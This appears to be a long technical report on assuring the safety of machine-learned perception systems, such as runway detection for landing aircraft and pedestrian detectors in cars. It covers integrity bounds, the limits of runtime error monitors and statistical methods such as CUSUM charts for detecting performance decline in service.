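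For comparison, the horizontal alert limit for LPV-200 is 40 metres, so four corners alone would not be enough. Thirty points would bring the bound along the runway within that limit at 1 kilometre, but the simulation allowed an integrity risk 50 times higher than LPV-200 does.

### When the stated uncertainties are wrong

Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, list the assumptions behind an integrity calculation: how large normal errors are, how they depend on one another, which faults can occur and how often. If one of these is wrong, the calculation can be correct but still be a poor guide to the real risk. They also warn that an interval with the right coverage is not automatically a protection level.

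The protection level is proportional to the noise standard deviation that the network predicts. If the predicted standard deviations are half as large as they should be, the protection level will be too. Any integrity claim therefore requires the network to be calibrated, for rare, large errors as well as typical ones.

A calibration curve mostly shows typical errors. Even if none of the 1,261 validation images had produced an error beyond some bound, the 3/p rule would support only a claim that such errors occur in fewer than 0.24% of images. To support a claim of fewer than 5 in a million, a team would need 600,000 independent images with no such error.

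Small departures from the normal distribution can greatly change how often large errors occur. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, simulated noise in which a quarter of the errors came from a distribution three times as wide as the rest. Under this noise, the fast linear method for estimating the pose's uncertainty, which assumes normal errors, performed poorly and appeared overconfident. For a single coordinate, errors would exceed 4.56 standard deviations about 2,100 times in a million, compared with 5 times if they were normally distributed.

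Satellite engineers use a normal distribution wide enough to cover the real errors, including the rare ones. A team could do the same for a camera, but the protection levels would be larger, and the team would need enough data to know how wide to make the distribution.

Suitable data are scarce. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that LARD and similar collections consist mainly of separate images and lack the continuous approaches and condition labels that engineers need to build and check error bounds. Separate images also cannot show whether a warning would arrive within the time to alert. The PASS simulator produces continuous approaches, but it doesn't calculate protection levels, and someone still has to show that its errors resemble those of a real camera.

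*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on positioning in road tunnels, recommends calling such a figure a "candidate" bound until a team has evidence on coverage, missed warnings and time to alert. That term fairly describes the camera results so far.

### When errors occur together

The simulation with 30 points treated the errors at those points as independent. In real sensor data, however, Valentin and colleagues (2024) found that errors at different corners were sometimes correlated. When they simulated correlated errors but left the correlation out of the calculation, every method they tried was overconfident.

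Correlation also reduces the benefit of extra points. If 30 points have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one pixel, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.18 pixels. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.84 pixels, because extra points hardly reduce the error they share. The protection-level formula can include correlation, but only if the team has measured it.

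Faults can also occur together. If each of the four corners were independently faulty in 1 of 10,000 images, two or more would be faulty together in about 6 of every 100 million images, which is negligible. But if each were faulty in 1 of 100 images, this would happen in about 600 of every million, or 60 times the risk budget. The method could not then give a valid bound at the budgeted level of risk, because it cannot allow for two faulty corners out of four.

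The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a calibrated fault model for such networks. For satellites, engineers can use years of service history and the operators' published commitments. According to *Advanced RAIM*, the history is not enough without the commitments.

The 184-metre error in the earlier paper is also a reason to doubt that corners fail independently, because a network that misjudges where the runway ends will misplace both far corners. The residual test caught that error, but a protection level based on four corners doesn't cover it. If such errors occurred more than once in 100,000 images, they alone would exceed the risk budget unless the team could show that the test catches nearly all the dangerous ones.

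Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, note that often more than 10% of visual measurements are wrong, whereas two satellites rarely fail at once. Their method discards the least consistent measurements and assumes at most one fault remains. They tested it on five recorded drone flights, using a conventional program to match image features to a map.

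With the program's default noise setting, the protection level contained the true error in one direction in about 85% of images from one flight and 95% from the others. A conventional bound of three standard deviations contained it in only 22% to 54%. Allowing for a fault helped, but even 95% is far below what a landing requires. When the researchers assumed more noise, coverage rose to nearly 100% on four flights, so the result depends heavily on that setting.

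### Faults that leave no disagreement

RAIM detects disagreement between readings, so it cannot detect an error they share. If both readings on the line are 10 metres too high, their difference is still close to zero and the test passes. The average is wrong by 10 metres, well outside the protection level of 6.9 metres.

The same can happen with a camera. Suppose the network marks all four corners 20 pixels too far to the right. Turning the aircraft by about 0.16 degrees would move the corners in the simulated camera's image in almost the same way. The fit therefore gives the wrong orientation, but the calculated corners land almost exactly on the network's marks, so the residuals barely change. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect a fault if the errors of all the points are perfectly correlated.

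An error of 0.16 degrees may be harmless, but other consistent errors would not be. If an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 300 metres apart, the network could mark all four corners of the wrong one. The marks would fit together perfectly, but the calculated position would be wrong by 300 metres. Marking more points on the same runway would not reveal the error, because they would all be wrong in the same way.

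Satellite navigation has the same weakness. According to *Advanced RAIM*, a fault that affects a whole constellation of satellites can, in the worst case, shift the calculated position without making the measurements disagree. GLONASS, the Russian constellation, has had two faults that affected several satellites at once. Using a second constellation can protect against such faults, because the same fault is very unlikely to affect both. Similarly, a satellite position could provide a check on the camera and reveal that the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway. A landing system meant to work without satellites would need another independent source.

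### Learned functions without spare measurements

Valentin and colleagues suggest that their approach applies to a wide range of learned models. It applies wherever the outputs have to satisfy known constraints and there are more measurements than unknowns, but many learned components don't meet these conditions.

The pedestrian detector outputs a box, whose four edges provide four numbers. A person on flat ground has four unknowns: distance, sideways position, height and width. Some combination of these fits almost any box exactly, which leaves no residual to test. A lidar measurement of the distance would add a fifth number to check against the other four, but only for a pedestrian the detector has found.

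A network that classifies traffic signs or blood cells outputs a label, and no geometric rule connects that label to anything else in the image. The helicopter-weight estimator outputs a single physical quantity, so it also needs an outside value to compare against. For example, the crew could subtract the fuel burned from the take-off weight and treat a large difference between the result and the estimate as a sign of a fault.

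## How well do runtime monitors catch dangerous errors?

A satellite receiver uses spare measurements to check its own position, but most learned components have no such measurements. Their developers must use less direct monitors, such as a check for unusual images, and the safety case must state how many dangerous errors those monitors catch. In published tests, such monitors often missed a large share of the errors, rejected many correct outputs, or did both.

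### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, but whether an input is unfamiliar doesn't determine whether the network's output is correct. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images will accept the dangerous output when a detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene. It will also reject a correct detection in a snowstorm unlike anything in the training data.

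In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of a network's errors it would catch. They used two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some had altered brightness, blur or resolution, and some contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network.

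A network always misclassifies objects that belong to none of its classes, so new objects are the easiest case for a novelty detector. Even with new objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because the network also misclassified familiar images. In the sets without new objects, the detector missed more of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

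The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of their test images, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. They therefore recommend scoring monitors on how well they detect the inputs that the network gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope inputs. The choice of score also changed which monitor looked best.

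Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared the two approaches on a network that detects people in everyday photographs. Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people. The researchers set each monitor to reject about 5% of the photographs in which the network had found everyone, then measured the share of people the network had found in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three novelty detectors raised this share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, while a monitor trained on examples of the network's own failures raised it to 84.5%.

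That comparison favours the last monitor, because the novelty detectors learned only from photographs with no misses. The measure also ignores people in rejected photographs, so a monitor can improve its score by rejecting crowds. But neither objection explains why the novelty detectors did hardly better than no monitor at all.

An error on a familiar image may not be detectable from the image or the network's confidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features the network normally relies on are present, because a valid-looking image can produce a confident output without them. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats novelty detection as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on sensors, data flow and response time.

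### Three measures for a safety case

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures of a monitor's effect. Let S be a score for the safety of everything that follows an output, and M a score for the system's progress with its task. Averaged over the operational design domain,

- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
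- residual hazard = S with a perfect network − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

In the simplest version, every wrong output counts equally. The safety gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, and the residual hazard is the share on which it accepts one. These two add up to the network's error rate. The availability cost is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a correct output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures to compare monitors for cars.

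Counting every error equally can be misleading, as researchers found when they simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake. Their monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or a bounding box appeared implausibly. They ran one scenario, in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, 53 times with different image faults.

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
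|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection error | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when they were counted frame by frame, with little downside. However, it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The car stopped permanently at the first alarm, so one early false alarm ended the run. Even these results overstate how well the monitor works, because the simulated car could stop instantly.

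False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of their examples, a drone in an emergency looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor checks each candidate site. If the monitor rejects the only safe one, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored by candidate sites, but about a third when scored by where the drone ended up.

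### When errors are rare

Suppose 100 of a million camera frames contain a dangerous error. A monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames.

| | Dangerous error | No dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, the car would have a false alarm about every three seconds. It could perhaps drive a little more slowly in response, but it could not brake hard each time. To make even half the alarms real, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or 1 frame in 11,000.

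A test set with many errors hides this problem. If 2,000 of 10,000 test frames contain a dangerous error, the same monitor catches 1,800 of them and raises 80 false alarms, so 96% of its alarms are real. This share depends on the error rate, so the team has to recalculate it using the rate it expects in service.

### Combining frames

One remedy is to act only after alarms in three successive frames. Suppose the 100 dangerous frames form ten errors of ten frames each, and the monitor's mistakes are independent from frame to frame. The chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a million, so the car would respond falsely about once in the nine hours. The monitor would still have a 99.5% chance of catching each ten-frame error.

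The benefit disappears if the monitor's mistakes persist. If the shadow of a bridge causes a false alarm for a full second, the alarm lasts 30 successive frames. The 10,000 false alarms then form about 330 longer ones, and waiting for three in a row removes none of them. Likewise, if the monitor misses the error in one image of the woman in the dark coat, it will probably miss it in the next nine. Waiting for three alarms in a row also means that an error lasting only two frames can never trigger a response.

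Recorded driving data suggest that persistence is a problem. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that uses internal values of a lidar-based object detector to predict whether it has missed any road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead. The detector missed at least one in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. When set to catch 95% of those frames, a monitor that used one frame at a time raised false alarms on 82% of the others. Using four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, reduced this only to 76%.

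A setting that caught only half the errors still raised false alarms on 24% of the good frames. The detector's confidence predicted errors worse than chance, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which raises the top confidence score.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues compared monitors for the network that finds the runway from a landing aircraft. They divide monitors by the threat that each addresses:

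- **Operating conditions.** The aircraft is outside the operational design domain, for example too far to one side.
- **Unfamiliar data.** The aircraft is inside the domain, but the image is unlike the training images.
- **Errors on familiar data.** The network fails even though the image resembles its training data. A monitor for these errors examines the network's internal values or outputs.

The researchers built one monitor of each type, using the checks described earlier on position, image properties and internal values. The images came from the LARD collection. Only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images were inside the operational design domain, so the researchers discarded the rest. They split the remaining images by runway, with 22 for training and five for validation, because two images of the same runway are too similar to count as separate evidence.

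The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately. The last column below is calculated from the published results, and the other figures are percentages of all test images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
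|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Conditions + unfamiliar data | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21% |
| Conditions + internal values | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| Unfamiliar data + internal values | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

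Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs. They rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because each one added to the errors caught, but any unrelated monitors would do that, even ones that rejected images at random.

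This comparison somewhat undervalues the monitor of operating conditions, which is meant to keep the system within the limits for which there is evidence. The network was right on 78% of the images outside those limits, compared with 80% inside, so rejecting them did little to reduce errors. In service, an aircraft on a normal approach should seldom be outside the limits, so this monitor would reject far fewer images.

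The monitor of internal values rejected about 8% of the correct outputs. If the deployed network were wrong on 1 image in 10,000 and the monitor performed as it did here, about 1 in 4,200 of its alarms would correspond to an actual error.

The researchers then degraded the test images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. At the highest brightness, the monitor for unfamiliar data caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. Under medium frosted blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, yet this monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without blur.

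The monitor of internal values cannot react when the network misses the runway completely, and it caught only 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### How further training can weaken a monitor

If a team could assess the main component and its monitor separately, it could combine the two results to estimate the accident rate. For example, if the component creates a hazard once in 1,000 km and the monitor prevents 90% of the resulting accidents, the car should have one accident in 10,000 km. The team could then improve the component without measuring the monitor again.

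Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this reasoning can fail. In the CARLA simulator, a neural network learned to drive by trial and error, while a conventional program, the monitor, used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They recorded every run without the monitor, then replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but never cause them.

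The table compares the network at the second and final stages.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

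In all four conditions, further training made the network safer on its own but the monitored car less safe. A team that reused the monitor's earlier success rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

The monitor's success rate falls when training mainly removes errors that the monitor could handle. Suppose a network causes 50 easy hazards, where the monitor prevents 90% of accidents, and 10 hard ones, where it prevents 10%. The monitor prevents 46 of the 60 accidents and leaves 14. If training removes 40 of the easy hazards, the monitor prevents only 10 of the remaining 20 accidents, but the car is still safer because 10 accidents occur instead of 14.

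The car becomes less safe only if training also creates more hard hazards. If the network now causes 10 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, it causes half as many hazards as at first, but accidents rise from 14 to 19.

Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that this is common. Even their final network crashed at least once every 3.5 km without the monitor, so a mature product might behave differently. But the experiment shows that developers can't assume a monitor's success rate will carry over to a new version of the network. If they retrain the pedestrian detector to recognise road workers, they have to test the new detector and its monitor together.

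### Shared blind spots

A monitor can miss a network's errors if both learned from the same data. If no training image showed a person in a wheelchair, a network that detects people may miss one, and a monitor trained on the same images has had no example of that error. Labels can cause the same problem. If labellers overlooked half-hidden people, the network learns to ignore them, and a monitor trained to predict its errors learns that ignoring them is correct. A test that uses labels from the same labellers would not reveal the network's mistake or the monitor's.

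Networks also make too few errors on their training images for a monitor to learn from. One network that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, or 0.25%, compared with 6% of new ones. They found that a monitor should at least not treat the misclassified training images as examples of correct behaviour. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught by one type of monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

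Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on the detector's own training photographs and gave it a second source of information, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. The second network helped, but a monitor that used it alone reached only 69.1%, compared with 84.5% for the monitor that combined it with information about the detector.

A team can look for shared blind spots by sorting the detector's errors by cause and reporting the percentage the monitor catches for each cause. A monitor that catches 90% of errors overall may still catch none from a particular cause.

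### Are monitor results reproducible?

Several of these research groups have published their code, so outsiders can rerun the tests on the same data. It is much less certain that a monitor would perform similarly on other data.

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that the team chooses. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of threshold depends on knowing the threat in advance. They tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including new objects, blur and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold in four ways: on ordinary images alone, or on ordinary images plus examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine.

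The monitors did best when the researchers had tuned them on ordinary images and examples of the threat they would face. But a monitor is meant to protect against threats that nobody foresaw, and a team with examples of a threat would normally use them to train the network. Tuning on ordinary images alone generally worked better than adding examples of the other eight threats. Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier published results, many of which assumed knowledge of the threat, may not represent performance in service.

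Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor also helped less on new data. They kept the threshold from ordinary photographs and applied it to six other image sets. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over all six sets, which included sketches and tattoos, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, a gain of about 5 percentage points, compared with 20 on ordinary photographs. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, which its own results contradict.

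Retraining a monitor on the same data can change its performance. Yatbaz and colleagues trained theirs with three random seeds. A threshold-independent summary score hardly varied, but at a fixed threshold the monitors caught 66% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A safety case therefore has to use results for the particular monitor installed in the car, just as it has to use results for the particular network.

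A monitor's success rate is also uncertain when it is estimated from only a few real failures. In the simulated braking test, the monitor prevented about four of eight accidents. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be 16% to 84%. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 independent errors, the interval would be 82% to 95%.

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous errors, a team needs to test it on about 300 independent errors with no misses. If a detector makes a dangerous error in 1 frame in 10,000 and each error lasts ten frames, the team has to label 30 million frames, or about 280 hours of video at 30 frames per second, to find that many. If the detector made a tenth as many errors, the team would have to label 2,800 hours.

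Teams therefore often create failures artificially, by corrupting images or simulating bad weather. This produces plenty of errors, but the results depend on which corruption the team chose. The landing monitors, for example, responded differently to brightness and frosted blur. Tests on stored images may also be too optimistic. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulated driving revealed several safety violations that tests on stored images missed.

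## How does a decline in service come to light?

The monitors described so far check a single output or a few seconds of output, so they can all miss a slow decline. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 200 when the car goes on sale and 1 in 100 two years later. No single car has enough recorded misses to reveal the change. It shows only in data from many cars over weeks or months, and only if someone knows which of the detector's outputs were wrong.

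### What can change

A frozen network can become less safe because its inputs change, because the correct answers change, or because people use it differently.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the first two changes in terms of probability. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each correct answer for a given input. A sudden rise in electric scooter use is feature drift because more scooters appear in the camera images, but a scooter rider is still a person to avoid. The new equipment that would cause errors in the helicopter-weight estimator is an example of concept drift, because the same measurements would then correspond to a different weight.

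Changes in use can be harder to see. A driver who has watched the car brake correctly a hundred times may stop looking at the road. Each miss by the detector is then more dangerous, even though the miss rate has not changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) records the term "interpretive drift" for such changes in users' behaviour. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three expert workshops and 87 papers. According to its participants and sources, the interaction between people and AI systems is understudied.

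A successful system can also change the data used to judge it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that an effective model should affect the world around it. If doctors give antibiotics early in response to sepsis alerts, fewer of the flagged patients become seriously ill, and the alerts may look more like false alarms.

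A team can detect feature drift from the inputs alone. It needs correct answers to detect concept drift. To detect a change in use, it has to observe the users, for example by measuring how long drivers look away from the road.

### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

SafeML is a family of methods for comparing inputs from service with the training data. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, propose the following procedure:

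1. During training, the team stores the distribution of each input feature for each class.
2. In service, the system collects recent inputs in a buffer and sorts them by the class the network gives them.
3. A program measures the statistical distance between the stored and recent distributions.
4. If the distance is small, the system keeps relying on the network. If it is large, the system switches to an alternative or alerts a person.

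One of the distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the training images but 55% of last week's images are darker than some level, the distance for brightness is at least 0.25.

The size of the buffer determines how small a change the team can detect. With a very large training set, a conventional test at the 5% level flags a distance above about 0.12 if the buffer holds 120 independent images, and above about 0.014 if it holds 10,000. A large buffer will therefore also reveal harmless differences, such as slightly darker images in autumn.

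Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, calculated the buffer size from the smallest difference they wanted to detect. For a classifier of driving styles in the CARLA simulator, this gave 91 samples. They added a margin and used 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second. The method separated good batches from bad ones fairly well for a moderate driver but much worse for a dangerous one. The test was easy, because a batch counted as bad only if the classifier got every frame wrong. Successive frames are also far from independent.

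Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels, which is riskier. On one artificial data set, a simple classifier was right 59% of the time on average, but the accuracy estimates from five of the distance measures ranged from 76% to 99%. The classifier separates classes with a straight line, which cannot work for this data set's pattern, even when the inputs closely resemble the training data.

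SafeML is still used in research. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines it with information on speed, distance and sensor quality in a simulated convoy of vehicles. If a traffic sign looks unlike the training data, the vehicles fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

A hospital may want to monitor a model's inputs as well as its errors, because its patients can change without the model's score falling. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. It found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to notice that the images had changed, and that the success of direct checks on the images depended heavily on the number of images and on patient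 characteristics.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Once a team has correct answers, it can track the miss rate directly. If it runs a statistical test every week and raises an alarm when the result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year of independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Each test also uses only that week's data, so a small rise that persists for months may never be large enough in any one week to trigger an alarm.

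A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) carries the evidence forward. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major use of the version for yes-or-no outcomes was to check whether a surgeon's patients had begun to die more often than expected. For the pedestrian detector, suppose the acceptable miss rate is 0.5% and the team wants to detect a rise to 1%. The total starts at zero, and the team updates it after each labelled encounter with a pedestrian:

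- After a miss, it adds ln(0.01 ÷ 0.005) = 0.693.
- After a correct detection, it subtracts ln(0.995 ÷ 0.99) = 0.00504.
- If the total falls below zero, it resets the total to zero.
- If the total reaches 5, it raises an alarm.

One miss therefore offsets about 138 correct detections. At the acceptable rate, the detector misses one person in 200 on average, so the total tends to fall back to zero. At the higher rate, it misses one in 100, and the total tends to rise.

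After the change, the average gain per encounter is

0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.00504 = 0.00194.

*Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) uses the same formula to measure the information in each yes-or-no result. Dividing the threshold of 5 by this value, 0.00194, gives about 2,600 labelled encounters before the alarm. Over those encounters the detector misses about 26 people, and the team has to distinguish that from the 13 it would miss without the decline.

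The estimate is slightly pessimistic because the reset at zero limits how far a run of good results can lower the total. A fuller calculation gives an average of about 2,200. If the miss rate never rises, false alarms are more than 100,000 encounters apart on average. A threshold of 7 would make them about seven times rarer but would delay detection by another 1,000 encounters.

These delays come mostly from the data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) states the classical result that, when false alarms must be very rare, no method using the same observations has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Larger changes are much easier to detect. By the same division, a chart designed to detect a rise from 0.5% to 5% needs about 70 encounters.

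The team can also shorten the wait by keeping separate charts for different conditions. Suppose 10% of encounters happen at night and all the extra misses occur then. The night-time miss rate rises from 0.5% to 5.5%, and a chart designed for that rise needs about 60 night-time encounters to detect it, or about 600 encounters in total. But each extra chart can raise false alarms, and the approach works only if the team has guessed which condition matters.

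*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing whether clinical risk models work equally well for different patient groups, reports a test of such charts on medical data. The experiment had three runs for each of 16 diseases, with an artificial change introduced halfway through each run. At the most sensitive setting, the chart detected 41 of the 48 changes, half of those in the window in which they began, but 11 runs had a false alarm. At the strictest setting, it detected 38, with a median delay of two windows, and three runs had a false alarm.

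*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies CUSUM to another property, whether an image classifier's stated probabilities still match the outcomes. This can reveal that a network has become overconfident, but like a chart of misses, it requires the correct answers.

### Tests that a team can check at any time

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. If an alarm means recalling thousands of cars, a manufacturer may prefer to limit the probability that a false alarm ever happens. Timans and colleagues do this with "testing by betting". The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, encounter after encounter, that the miss rate is above the limit. After each encounter, it multiplies its stake by

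1 + λ(z − ε),

where ε is the limit, z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct detection, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on past results.

With a limit of 0.5% and λ = 1, a miss multiplies the stake by 1.995 and a correct detection multiplies it by 0.995. At a miss rate of exactly 0.5% the bet is fair, so the stake does not grow on average. An alarm set at a stake of 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how often the team checks. If the true miss rate is 1% from the first day, the stake reaches 20 after about 1,500 encounters.

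The guarantee makes detection slower if the decline starts late. During 10,000 encounters at the acceptable rate, this fixed bet typically reduces the stake to less than a millionth. If the miss rate then doubles, the stake needs about 9,400 more encounters to recover and reach 20. Practical methods adjust their bets to lose less, but they cannot avoid the added delay entirely. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that if a detector limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm, its expected delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change. CUSUM's expected delay does not grow this way, because CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur.

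For a component that will stay in service for ten years, CUSUM is usually more practical than the betting method if engineers can easily investigate an occasional false alarm. The betting method suits decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Waiting for the correct answers

Whichever test the team uses, it needs labelled encounters, and a fleet has few of them. Suppose the cars meet a million pedestrians a week but people have time to check only 100 encounters. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.5% to 1% then takes five or six months. In that time the detector misses over 100,000 more people than it would have at the old rate. Most of these extra misses will be harmless, because the person is not in the car's path or the detector finds them in the next frame, but some may not be. Checking 1,000 encounters a week would cut the wait to less than three weeks.

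The team also has to choose fairly which encounters to check. The car cannot report the people it failed to detect, so someone has to examine recordings in which it reported nobody. If the team checks only recordings in which a driver braked hard or a passenger complained, it finds the worst failures sooner but cannot calculate the miss rate from that sample. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that automated requests for feedback have the same problem, because the replies come mostly from unhappy users.

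In medicine, the correct diagnosis may not be known when the model assesses a scan. If a biopsy confirms or rules out a cancer three months later, even a perfect statistical test of the model's accuracy will detect a decline three months late.

NIST AI 800-4 lists missing high-quality ground truth among the main barriers to checking that a system still works as intended, and quotes a paper that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also asked whether anyone had established a baseline for performance, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. The CUSUM example needs both, with 0.5% as the baseline and 5 as the threshold. The report concentrates on generative AI and collects experts' views rather than testing any method, but its diagnosis agrees with *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues,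 2025). That review of 136 papers found that teams use drift as a stand-in for performance because correct answers are so often unavailable.

A second model can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a detector's miss rate. Suppose a team uses a large network, too slow to run in the car, to estimate the miss rate on 100,000 images and gets 0.8%. On a smaller set that people have also labelled, the network's estimate is 0.7%, but the human labels give 1.0%. The network appears to underestimate the rate by 0.3 percentage points, so the team corrects the 0.8% to 1.1%. The network's errors don't bias the corrected estimate as long as people keep labelling a random sample.

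Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built a continuous monitor on this principle. They gradually added noise to a classifier's input images, and at each step gave the monitor one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The classifier's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600.

| Monitor | Alarm |
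|---|---|
| Labels and a second model | About step 760 |
| Labels only | About step 800 |
| No labels | None during the test |

The second model saved about 40 of the 200 steps, which is a useful but modest gain. The researchers allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

Another drawback of their monitor is that it reacts more slowly the longer it has been in service, because it tracks the average error since deployment. If the miss rate is 0.5% for a year and then doubles, the average takes another year to reach 0.75%. A safety team would do better to track a recent period or use a chart that resets.

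### A sepsis alert at an outside hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model is an older example of what outsiders can find when they have the correct answers. Epic, an American supplier of medical-records software, sold hospitals a model that scores patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019.

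Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, and chance gives 0.5. At the alert level the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 843 of its 6,971 alerts, about one in eight, were correct.

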